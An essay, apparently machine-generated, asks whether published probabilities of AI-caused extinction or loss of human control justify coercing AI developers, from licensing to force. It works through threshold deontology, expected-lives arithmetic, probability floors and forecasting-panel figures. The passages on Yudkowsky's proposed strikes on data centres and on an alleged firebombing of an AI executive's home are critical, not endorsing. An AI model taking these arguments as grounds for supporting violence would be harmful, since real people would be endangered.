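# Do estimates of AI extinction risk justify coercion?

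## The argument from extinction risk to coercion

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence think it may kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans, and many of them estimate the probability of this. Campaigners and legislators cite these estimates to support measures that would force AI developers to slow down or stop, ranging from licences to missile strikes. Forcing people is ordinarily wrong, but threshold deontology, a position in moral philosophy, holds that rules of this kind give way when enough harm is at stake. If that is right, whether coercion is justified depends largely on whether the published probabilities are high enough and reliable enough to meet the threshold.

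The question became public in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to), replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced his post, which said, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger personally put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human ability, and was not clearly on track to find one.

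Coxon's complaint was more about how AI companies behave than about how likely extinction is. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, though not fake. He said that researchers see the danger and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

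His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In a poll dated the day after his resignation, 64% of roughly 2,300 respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen (2026), who cites the figure in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, warns that the pollster leans Democratic and has been criticised for leading questions. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, which was unlikely to pass Congress. In November, four organisations sued in San Francisco to stop five AI developers. Their lawyers' filing, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair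 Competition Law* (2026), rests in part on the "intolerably high odds" of disaster that the companies assign to their own work.

Even if Hubinger's figure is right, it does not by itself establish what anyone may do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) raised a milder form of this problem in October in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He asked whether he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years. He could make that effort with his own time. But a law that closes a laboratory coerces other people, many of whom do not share the belief, so it needs a justification that voluntary effort does not.

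### Constraints and thresholds

Suppose a surgeon could save five dying people by killing a healthy person and transplanting the organs. Consequentialists, who judge choices by the states of affairs they bring about, have some trouble explaining why the surgeon may not do this. Deontologists can explain it easily, because they think morality contains constraints, which are rules against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would bring about more good.

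Deontologists face their own problem when following a rule would have terrible consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes the standard case, in which a hidden nuclear device will kill a great many people unless A tortures an innocent person, B. An absolutist says that A may not torture B, however many people would die. This is roughly the position in the saying "do justice though the world perish", which Kant endorsed. A threshold deontologist says that A may not torture B to save two people but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies between those numbers.

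Most people already reason this way in smaller cases. Taking a neighbour's car without asking is wrong if you only want to be on time for dinner, but hardly anyone would call it wrong if you were taking a bleeding child to hospital.

Torture takes more to excuse than the car does, and the sliding-scale version of the theory accounts for this. Its threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong, so less has to be at stake to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The simpler version has one fixed threshold for every wrong. The sliding scale seems to fit coercion better, since a reporting requirement and an air strike are both coercive, but few people would want the same test for both. Philosophers still disagree about where any threshold lies and why it should lie there.

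### What counts as coercion

Coercion means making people act or refrain by force, legal penalty or threat. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) takes a more exact definition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which one person gets another to choose from a restricted set of options, either by force or by threatening to make them worse off if they choose anything else.

Even mild, ordinary laws fall under this definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, makes this point even though it counts against his own side. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky 2026) begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's joke that people who don't pay their taxes get fined, people who don't pay the fine go to jail, and people who try to escape from jail get shot. A licence requirement for training large AI models is backed by force in the same way, although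 only developers who keep ignoring the rules eventually face the police. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban and says openly that he is invoking force.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) treats coercion as prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless justified, and compares it in this respect to murder and marital infidelity. The comparison seems too strong for a duty to file safety reports, but the paper rightly places the burden of justification on whoever does the coercing.

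Unlike B, the torture victim, who has done nothing, an AI developer is putting everyone else's life at risk if the warnings are true. Stopping the developer looks more like taking the keys from a drunk driver than like torturing B. Yudkowsky, a libertarian by inclination, reasons along these lines. He would let informed customers decide about a product that endangers only them, leave one that harms bystanders to cities or countries, and use treaties to deal with one that can kill people on the other side of the planet. The risk to others probably does make it easier to justify acting against the people who create the danger. It does much less to justify the burden a ban would place on everyone else, such as the small firm whose model would never have hurt anybody, or the patient waiting for a drug that AI would have found sooner.

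### What the probability is a probability of

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability. He can't calculate it from past cases, the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, because there are no past human extinctions to count.

People in AI circles call such credences p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026) wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The time horizon also varies, since Hubinger gave a decade and many people give no date.

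The events themselves need separating, because a threshold that depends on how much harm is at stake will treat them differently:

- Extinction is the death of all human beings.
- An existential catastrophe is extinction, or else a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. It could happen without a single death, if people lived on comfortably under machines they could never again overrule.
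- A global catastrophe, in the forecasting studies that ask about it, is the death of at least 10% of humanity within a short period. Today that would be more than 800 million people.

Every extinction is also an existential catastrophe, so a person's probability for existential catastrophe must be at least as high as their probability for extinction, and it may be much higher. A global catastrophe need not be existential, since the survivors of a plague that killed one person in ten might rebuild.

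Public arguments often conflate extinction with a broader set of bad outcomes. Hubinger was talking about extinction, but Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote the same week of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is wider. The lawyers at Platkin LLP refer to the deaths of literally every human being, and a few paragraphs later they cite the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes other than extinction. The meaning of "x-risk" also varies by writer. It is usually short for existential risk, but Gowers uses it only for extinction by AI.

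### A ladder of measures

"Coercion" covers proposals that have little in common except that somebody ends up with no choice. In rough order of severity:

1. Disclosure duties and licences. Developers must report what their systems can do, or get permission before they proceed. Under the Sanders–Casar bill advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, Cappelletti reported.
2. A legal ban with penalties. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose up to 20 years in prison for people who violate their ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.
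3. Seizure of computing hardware. Governments take control of the specialised chips that large AI systems need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would gather them into monitored facilities, largest clusters first, with aerial surveillance to catch smugglers.
4. Sanctions or force between states. These start with export controls and end with war. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips and diplomacy failed, Yudkowsky would have the great powers destroy it with conventional weapons, and he accepts some risk of nuclear retaliation.
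5. Private force. Individuals attack AI companies or the people who run them, with no public authority behind them.

The last of these has already happened, if prosecutors are right. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that in April 2026 a 20-year-old from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of an AI company's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He is presumed innocent. According to Fortune (2026), police say he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction".

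That attack would rank well below a missile strike on a data centre if the ladder measured damage, but private force is at the top because it is unpredictable. A law comes from a short list of known sources, and people can learn what it forbids and avoid breaking it. They cannot do that with strangers who have each decided for themselves whom to attack. Yudkowsky bases most of his case for lawful force on this difference. It seems a real one, though it does not make a strike less dangerous for people who live near the data centre.

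### The argument in premises

Put together, the case for any one of these measures runs as follows.

1. The constraint against coercion gives way when the harm to be averted is above some threshold.
2. Without the measure, the probability of catastrophe is *p*.
3. The measure would lower *p* by enough to clear that threshold.
4. The people who coerce are entitled to rely on these estimates.
5. So the measure is permissible.

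The argument has to be made separately for each measure on the ladder, because both the threshold and the effect on *p* change with the measure. The benefit of a measure depends on how much it reduces *p*. If a licensing law lowers the probability from 10% to 9%, its benefit is that one percentage point, and the other nine remain with or without the law. The size of *p* only sets an upper limit on the benefit, since no measure can remove more risk than there is.

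Gowers notes that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability). In the example above, saving a thousand lives was enough to permit torture. So either the case for coercion is overwhelming at almost any value of *p*, or something is wrong with multiplying lives by probabilities.

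The first premise is disputed partly because absolutists reject it outright and threshold deontologists disagree about how to count a merely possible death. The second is disputed because informed people's estimates of *p* range from negligible to nearly certain. Franzen, for example, thinks that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value its existence.

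If the measure does not work, the third premise fails whatever the size of *p*. Yudkowsky compares private violence to killing puppies because a child has terminal cancer, which would not cure the child however certain the parent was of the diagnosis. He argues that attacking one researcher or company would not save the world, because the others would keep buying the same chips. Such an attack might even raise the risk. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* warns that violence could destroy what little chance there is of international action.

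On the fourth premise, even people who take the warnings seriously doubt that anyone can check them. The Axios editors who urged members of Congress to pay attention to the warnings also called them "impossible to validate or appraise". The plaintiffs in San Francisco get around this by quoting the defendants. A company has little ground to object when others act on odds its own chief executive announced. But a general ban would also bind firms and countries whose leaders never announced such odds.

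The size of *p* does not depend on what a high *p* would justify. People who dislike the conclusion sometimes argue that *p* cannot be high because a high *p* could justify violence. Yudkowsky calls this deranged, and he is right about the logic. Someone who finds the conclusion intolerable has to give up one of the premises, but it need not be the one about probability.

There are three general answers. The first is that any plausible estimate crosses the threshold, because extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it would be enough. The second is that coercion becomes permissible only once the people who understand the technology broadly agree that the risk is high. The third is that no current estimate lifts the constraint against coercion, either because the numbers are too weakly grounded or because probabilities of this kind can never override the constraint. A person can give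 different answers for different forms of coercion. They might think that any plausible estimate justifies a reporting duty, that a ban requires expert consensus, and that no estimate could ever justify firebombing.

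## How a threshold works when the catastrophe is only probable

Suppose we know that everyone will die if a government leaves a laboratory open, and that closing it will save them all. Any threshold deontologist would let the government close it, since no sensible threshold is higher than the world's population. Real disputes about AI are harder because the deaths are only possible. A threshold deontologist first has to explain why a constraint should give way at one number of deaths and not at another, and then decide how much a possible death counts.

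### The charge of arbitrariness

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, is a prominent defender of thresholds, and he sets them very high. He thinks an interrogator will hardly ever face a situation extreme enough to justify torturing an innocent person, and that in all other situations the rule against torture should work as an absolute rule would. A threshold this high keeps most of what attracts people to constraints, but doesn't require you to let a city die to avoid harming one person.

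Larry Alexander, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on deontology with Moore, thinks the threshold is ad hoc. According to the summary of his objection in Moore's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), deontologists add thresholds only to escape counterexamples that would otherwise refute their theory, and nothing else in the theory gives a reason to expect one.

Anthony Ellis illustrates the complaint in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. Terrorists will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. Most deontologists say you must not commit the murder to save one hostage, but those who believe in thresholds say you may do it to save a plane with 400 people on board. For them, the murder must become permissible somewhere between 1 and 400. The difference between right and wrong is surely not arbitrary, so if the threshold is 27, there should be a reason it isn't 26. Ellis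 doubts that we could learn anything further about the harm that would settle the matter. He also rejects the answer that a wise person would simply judge where the line falls, because judgement needs considerations to work on and he can't see what they would be.

Ellis thinks the deeper problem is that the two sides seem to have no common measure. He contrasts murder with speeding. Speed limits exist to prevent deaths and injuries, so when a driver breaks one to get a heart attack patient to hospital, we can weigh the danger of speeding against the danger of delay. The constraint against murder does not exist to minimize deaths, because if it did, murdering one person to save two would be fine.

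Moore replies that the weighing starts well below the threshold. A person who refuses to murder one to save two already has two conflicting obligations and follows the more stringent one. When murdering one would save 400, the obligation to save lives is more stringent, so the person follows that instead. The same principle explains both choices, so the threshold doesn't require a separate one. Moore accepts that someone still has to give a non-circular explanation of what makes one obligation more stringent than another.

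This seems a better reply to Alexander than to Ellis. It makes a threshold look like a natural part of deontology, but it doesn't locate the threshold, and an absolutist can still say that the constraint wins in small cases because no number of lives could ever outweigh it. A blurred threshold still gives clear answers in cases far from it, such as certain extinction, but a small change in the probability of extinction may be too close to the threshold for a clear answer.

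Coercion probably falls between murder and speeding. Rules against it protect people's freedom rather than their lives, so Ellis's problem about a common measure arises. But legislatures routinely trade freedom against safety, which gives people more guidance than they have with murder.

### How people respond when the numbers change

In most experiments on moral dilemmas, participants say whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, and researchers classify them as consequentialists or deontologists by their answers. A single question can't detect a threshold because the number of lives at stake is fixed. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes experiments that varied that number. Participants read about Harry, whose plan to save people from a terrorist attack requires the death of a bystander, and rated on an eleven-point scale how confident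 they were that he should or should not go ahead.

Most participants were confident that Harry should not kill 99 people to save 100. They split about evenly on killing one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100. A consequentialist should treat killing 99 to save 100 the same as killing one to save two, because each leaves one more person alive. An absolutist should reject all three. The overall pattern looks like a threshold much lower than Moore's.

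The threshold also seems to depend on the ratio of people saved to people killed. Participants gave nearly identical answers about killing one to save two, killing 10 to save 20 and killing 100 to save 200. If coercion works similarly, the more people a measure coerces, the more lives it should have to save to be justified. A rule that binds a dozen companies should then have a lower threshold than one that binds everybody who owns a powerful computer.

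In one study, participants apparently multiplied the number of victims by the probability of killing them, but did not do the same for the number of people saved. In the scenario, Bob could fire a rocket that would destroy a missile and save five people, but might kill bystanders. Participants were about as willing to accept a 1% chance of killing 100 bystanders as the certain death of one. However, they were generally in favour of sacrificing four people to save five for certain, and generally against sacrificing four for a 1% chance of saving 500, although the expected number saved is five in both cases.

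Coercing AI developers has this second structure. A ban is certain to restrict people but might not save anyone, and participants disliked that kind of trade-off. Nelkin and colleagues suggest that people may be following a principle, because many deontologists think that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save and that we have some choice about whom to save and how. Their dislike could also be the kind of risk aversion people show with money.

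None of this shows what anyone ought to do, and the participants were judging killings rather than licensing laws. Five hundred people are also far fewer than eight billion. But anyone who defends coercion by multiplying lives by probabilities can't assume that everyone already reasons this way.

### Multiplying lives by probability

On the multiplicative model, a probable harm weighs as much as its size times its probability. A 10% chance of a thousand deaths counts the same as a hundred certain deaths. Applied to coercion, the model gives a condition that any measure *m* has to meet. The measure is permissible only if

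**risk reduction × people killed ≥ T(*m*)**

Here T(*m*) is the measure's threshold, the number of lives it would have to save to be justified if it were certain to save them. Meeting the condition is not enough to justify the measure, since a gentler one might work just as well.

A fairly standard way to give a constraint a finite weight is to base it on the constraint's threshold. If a theory allows killing an innocent person only to save 1,000 or more, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it is natural to treat killing as 1,000 times worse than letting someone die. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, recommends the same approach for deontologists who are not absolutists. If an act that is certain to break a constraint has weight W, an act with probability *p* of breaking it has weight *p* × W.

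Philosophers who write about this mostly consider a person who is unsure whether an act will break a constraint, such as a driver who might hit a pedestrian. A law that closes laboratories would certainly coerce people, and the uncertainty is about whether it would save lives. We therefore multiply the number of lives it could save by the probability that it would save them.

The formula uses the risk reduction rather than P(doom) because a measure's benefit is only the risk it removes. If *p*₀ is the probability of extinction without the measure, *p*₁ the probability with it, and N the number of people alive, the measure saves (*p*₀ − *p*₁)N lives in expectation. One official might think a licensing law would lower the risk from 90% to 89.9%, while another thinks it would lower it from 1% to 0.9%. Both expect a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, so they should agree about how much the law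 would achieve even though they disagree enormously about P(doom).

With a world population of 8.3 billion, and supposing that extinction would kill all of them, the condition gives these figures:

| Threshold T(*m*), in lives | Risk reduction needed | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000012% | about 1 in 8 million |
| 1 million | 0.012% | about 1 in 8,300 |
| 1 billion | 12% | about 1 in 8 |

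The percentages are percentage points off the total risk, so 12% means going from, say, 20% to 8%.

P(doom) still limits how many lives a measure can be expected to save. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could never justify a measure that has to meet a threshold of a billion lives, because even eliminating the risk would save only 830 million in expectation. This limit hardly matters for the two lower thresholds. Even if the risk is just 1%, eliminating it would save more than 80 times the threshold of a million lives in expectation.

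So on this model the location of the threshold matters a great deal, often more than the probability of extinction. A pessimist's estimate of 90% is 90 times an optimist's 1%, but a threshold of a billion is a million times a threshold of a thousand. Ellis objected that nobody has a principled way to choose between such thresholds.

Gowers's figure of over eight million lives for a 0.1% reduction comes from the same multiplication. He gave it to explain why he had agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. Mathematicians who choose to work on AI safety coerce nobody, so their work doesn't have to meet a threshold, and almost any reduction would make it worthwhile. If a government achieved the same 0.1% by force, the eight million lives would be well above a threshold of a million but would fall short of a threshold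 of a billion by a factor of about 120. The calculation doesn't establish how large a reduction real measures could achieve, and some might increase the risk.

A finding by Nelkin and colleagues poses a problem for the claim that P(doom) cancels out. To save two people, participants were willing to raise four bystanders' chance of death from 0% to 25%, but not from 75% to 100%. Both increases are 25 percentage points, but participants objected much more to making death certain. If that reaction is sound and also applies to lowering risks, the starting level of risk matters. Nelkin and colleagues point out that deontologists have no worked-out theory to explain it. Until someone develops one, it seems safer to give each percentage point of risk the same weight, whatever the starting level.

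### Does risk change the act itself?

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists should not multiply at all. He imagines a farmer who could save days of travel by driving his truck across farmland where local children play. The truck is so high that he would not see them. He may not do this to sell his wheat, and he certainly may not do it in July, when the children are on holiday and more of them are there. In September, during the harvest, the children have strict orders to stay out. If the truck is carrying food to a famine, the farmer probably ought to drive across.

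Tenenbaum agrees that probability matters in these cases. If driving across is permissible because it will probably save the starving, it stays permissible when it becomes even more likely to save them. This doesn't show that the farmer should multiply each harm by its probability and compare the results, because many other rules also never count a higher chance of success against an act.

Multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability makes sense for an investor, who wants as much money as possible, and for a consequentialist, who wants as much good as possible. A deontologist of the kind Tenenbaum defends isn't trying to maximize anything. On his account, moral rules apply to what people intentionally do, and risk changes what they are doing. Driving over a child and driving through a field where a child might be are different acts, so the rule for the second is not a discounted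 version of the rule for the first.

For AI, this would mean that a permission to coerce people when doing so will save humanity can't just be scaled down by probability to cover cases where it only might. Governments would need a separate rule for coercing people as a precaution. That rule might be permissive, because we already stop people from recklessly endangering others, and we don't calculate the expected deaths first. It might also be strict about precautions that burden people who endanger nobody. Either way, showing that a ban would save eight million lives in expectation would not settle whether the ban is permissible.

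This is a serious challenge to the formula above, but a legislature choosing between a 1% and a 2% reduction in risk needs some way to compare them, and calling them different acts is little help. Tenenbaum's view seems more useful as a warning against reading too much into expected lives than as a replacement for counting them.

### Minimum probabilities

Another option is to keep the multiplication but add a probability floor, a minimum probability below which a harm can't lift a constraint, however large the harm. People already behave as though there were such a floor. You would drive to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, despite the minute chance of killing someone on the way. A floor would also stop governments from coercing people to prevent wildly improbable disasters simply because the death toll would be enormous.

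Anyone who proposes a floor for AI has to say whether it applies to P(doom) or to the amount by which a law reduces it. Suppose the floor is 0.1%. A P(doom) of 10% is far above it, but a licensing law that lowers the risk only from 10% to 9.95% falls below it, because the reduction is 0.05 percentage points. If the floor applies to P(doom), it hardly restricts coercion at all, since a useless law would meet it as easily as a good one. It makes more sense to apply the floor to the risk reduction, as the condition above does, and that is the version considered here.

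The floor brings back the arbitrariness problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question for cut-offs of this sort: why 0.1% and not 0.2% or 0.01%? A worse problem, which philosophers call agglomeration, is that small risks, each below the floor, can add up to a large one.

Suppose that 100 companies each run an independent 0.05% risk of causing human extinction. Stopping any one of them reduces the risk by no more than 0.05%, which is below the floor, so a government may not coerce any of them individually. But the probability that at least one of them causes extinction is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, which is an expected loss of about 400 million lives. A single law stopping all 100 companies would reduce the risk by well over the floor, so it could be permissible. It seems absurd that the answer should depend on whether the government passes one law or a hundred.

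Huemer has a similar example. Someone thinks that producing a masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief, if the chance of success is above some cut-off. They have $20,000, and two artists each need $10,000. Each artist's chance of success is slightly below the cut-off, so each gift on its own is wrong and the money should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above the cut-off, so giving to both is right. The theory therefore violates Huemer's principle that two wrongs don't make a right.

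His main target is a different kind of cut-off, which absolutists use to decide how sure they must be that an act won't break a constraint. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to punish the innocent, and a court may convict only when the chance of innocence is below some limit. Then every verdict in a large country might be acceptable even though the court system is almost certain to punish somebody innocent. If each court instead had to keep the combined risk from all trials so far below the limit, the standard of proof would rise towards certainty as trials accumulated, and a jury might have to acquit because of other juries' earlier convictions.

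Some deontologists respond by counting the risk to each person separately. Huemer illustrates what this can require with a hypothetical soldier who can end a just war in several ways. He could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. If nobody may face more than a 10% chance of having their rights violated, the soldier must launch the missile rather than shoot the brother, because each resident of the ten cities faces a chance of exactly 10%.

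Counting person by person does no better with the hundred AI companies, for a simpler reason. Extinction kills everybody, so all 100 risks fall on the same people. Each person has a 4.9% chance of being killed, but the government still can't coerce any company, because each one imposes only a 0.05% risk.

#### Ways to repair a floor

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, concedes part of this and proves it formally. He considers a society that each week takes a small, permissible risk that a child will be tortured, until the total risk passes the limit. A theory that forbids any act whose own risk exceeds a fixed cut-off, regardless of the alternatives, can't give consistent answers in such a case. But he shows that this doesn't defeat every theory with absolute constraints, because a theory could instead forbid an act when some other available act would be less wrongful.

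That approach would help with AI policy. A government would ask whether inspections could achieve as much as bombing a data centre while wronging fewer people, rather than whether bombing clears some fixed level of probability. If inspections could, the government would rule out bombing. However, Lee-Stronach is defending constraints that no amount of good can override, so he has no reason to say how many lives would override one. His proof shows that deontologists can handle risk without contradiction, but it doesn't specify where a threshold deontologist should put the threshold or the floor.

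In a later paper, *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith builds on work in which Lee-Stronach ignored risks below a certain level, and finds a further problem with such floors. Suppose your friend has a headache and you have 10 million pills, all painkillers except one, which is poisoned. If you may ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million, you may hand over a pill. If ten of the pills are poisoned, the chance of killing your friend is 1 in a million, so apparently you may not. But if you treat each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and you may ignore them all. If you also list every painkiller separately, every outcome is below the floor and you have nothing left to base a decision on.

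Anyone could use the same trick with AI. Extinction might come through an engineered virus, a war or something nobody has thought of, in any given year, from any given company. If these possibilities are divided finely enough, the probability of each is negligible. Lee-Stronach proposed comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely one, which ensures that at least one outcome still counts, but Smith shows that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the answer.

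His own solution is to measure the floor differently. A risk is small enough to ignore if the outcome would be abnormal, meaning it would call for special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need explaining, so you may disregard that risk when you go for the painkillers. If you spend an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward, your chance of infection in any particular second is tiny, but catching the disease in that second would need no special explanation, so dividing the hour into seconds doesn't let you ignore the risk.

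People would disagree about whether extinction by AI would need explaining. Those who think that powerful AI systems will have the wrong goals by default would say that it wouldn't, and would find survival more surprising. People who expect the usual testing and correction to work would say that it would, because a great deal must have gone wrong. So Smith's approach solves the slicing problem but makes the floor depend on a dispute that estimating the probability can't settle. Two people could both put the risk at 1% and disagree about whether a government may ignore it.

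A floor can also follow from theories that give each extra life less value, so that the total never exceeds a fixed limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000, so an act certain to kill an innocent person is never permissible. Coercion should count as a smaller loss than killing. If a coercive measure counted as a loss of 5 units, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 5 percentage points, because 5% of 100 is 5, and no increase in population would change that. This avoids a separate, arbitrary floor, but the numbers 5 and 100 are no easier to justify, and the billionth person saved has to count for much less than the first.

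### What a cut-off of 50% would measure

One philosopher, Tarsney, derives an exact cut-off from general principles in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, but the cut-off is easy to misread. In the paper's example, you have a ticket to a big game and then dimly remember promising to help your friend Petunia paint her house. You can't reach her to check, and Tarsney asks whether you should go to the game.

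Suppose that keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any disappointment. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that you promised to paint. Painting gives you a 50% chance of keeping a promise, the best result, and a 50% chance of 5. The game gives you a 50% chance of 20 and a 50% chance of breaking a promise, the worst result. For any level of value, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach it, and for some levels it is more likely. This is called stochastic dominance, and it is hard to see what reason you could have for choosing the game.

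If the chance that you promised is only 49%, painting no longer dominates. The game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20, and painting has a 49% chance. So in this simple case the cut-off is exactly 0.5.

The 0.5 refers to your credence that the risky option is morally wrong when you also have an alternative you know to be permissible, not to the probability of a catastrophe. An official choosing between banning AI training and leaving developers alone would have to estimate how likely the ban is to be wrong. She might put P(doom) at 60% and still be nearly sure that the ban is wrong because she thinks it would have no effect. Her colleague might put P(doom) at 2% and be fairly sure that requiring developers to file safety reports is permissible. The argument does not imply that governments may act once extinction is more likely than not, or that they must wait until then.

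The cut-off also depends on how simple the case is. On Tarsney's numbers, it falls to 0.4 if you are unsure whether you will enjoy the game because your team has a one in three chance of losing. He also presents it as a minimum standard, which leaves room for stricter rules. For example, a judge who is 49% sure that the defendant is innocent should not convict. Finally, the argument assumes that one option is certainly permissible. That is doubtful here, because a government that does nothing about a serious risk of extinction may also be doing wrong.

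On agglomeration, Tarsney suggests judging each choice separately and letting the verdict on a combination follow from the verdicts on its parts. That removes the contradiction, but he admits it has the strange result that whether you may do two things with a single action can depend on whether you could have done them separately. It would also give the wrong answer for the hundred companies if the government started from a floor, because a government that may not stop any one company considered alone would not be allowed to stop them all together.

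### People who would never be born

The figures so far count only the 8.3 billion people alive today. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes it worse.

Equivalence views hold that human extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. They imply that if everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity died out peacefully, nothing bad would have happened. If these views are right, the conversion figures need no change, at least as far as deaths are concerned.

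Further-loss views also count it as bad that there would be no more people. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing 100% is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only killing everyone destroys the whole future. Suppose the future would contain a trillion people, and each counts as much as a living person. Cutting the risk by 0.1% would then save a billion lives in expectation, enough to meet a threshold that previously required a 12% cut. Some estimates put the number of people who could one day live in the universe, most of them in computer simulations, as high as 10⁵⁸. With that many at stake, even the slightest reduction in risk would justify almost anything, which many people regard as a reason to distrust the method.

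Not every further-loss view leads to that conclusion. Some people think the further loss is moderate, or that it consists of things like unfinished science, which are hard to convert into a number of lives.

Threshold deontologists have a particular reason to be cautious about counting future people in full. Constraints are supposed to protect people who can object to how others treat them. The developer who goes to prison can object, and so can the people an AI system would kill, but someone who never exists can't. If missing generations count towards a threshold just as deaths do, a government could also be justified in forcing people to have children to prevent a peaceful, voluntary extinction. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", but hardly anyone who wants to regulate AI would accept forcing people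 to have them. This suggests that the case for coercion is stronger when it rests on the deaths of people now alive, though it doesn't prove that future people count for nothing.

But counting deaths leaves out the harm if humans lose control of their future and nobody dies. The formula then gives zero deaths, so preventing the loss is worth nothing, which can't be right. Using 8.3 billion deaths instead treats the loss of control as if it were extinction. Anyone who uses a P(doom) that covers both outcomes therefore has to say how much of it is extinction, and how many deaths a loss of control without extinction should count as.

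## What the published estimates say

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe run from 0.0001% to 99.99%. These two extremes aren't directly comparable, because the lowest is a forecast of human extinction by 2030, while the highest comes with no date and no definition of doom. Comparing a P(doom) with a threshold requires knowing which event it refers to, by when, and what the person assumed would happen first.

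### Forecasting panels

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a planned three-year panel of over 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a few years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, in the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

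The Wave 9 survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked experts how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as the loss of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median expert's answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the median expert gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These are overall forecasts, and the experts gave separate ones for slow and rapid AI progress.

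The institute also asked about a much smaller event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters are not generally relaxed about AI, and their reputation for optimism comes mainly from their answers to questions about extinction in an earlier project by the institute.

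That project was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, 169 forecasters took part from June to October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They made individual forecasts, then debated in teams and revised their numbers. Because forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for them, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what the other forecasters will say.

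Participants in the tournament gave separate estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years and for extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by then. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%.

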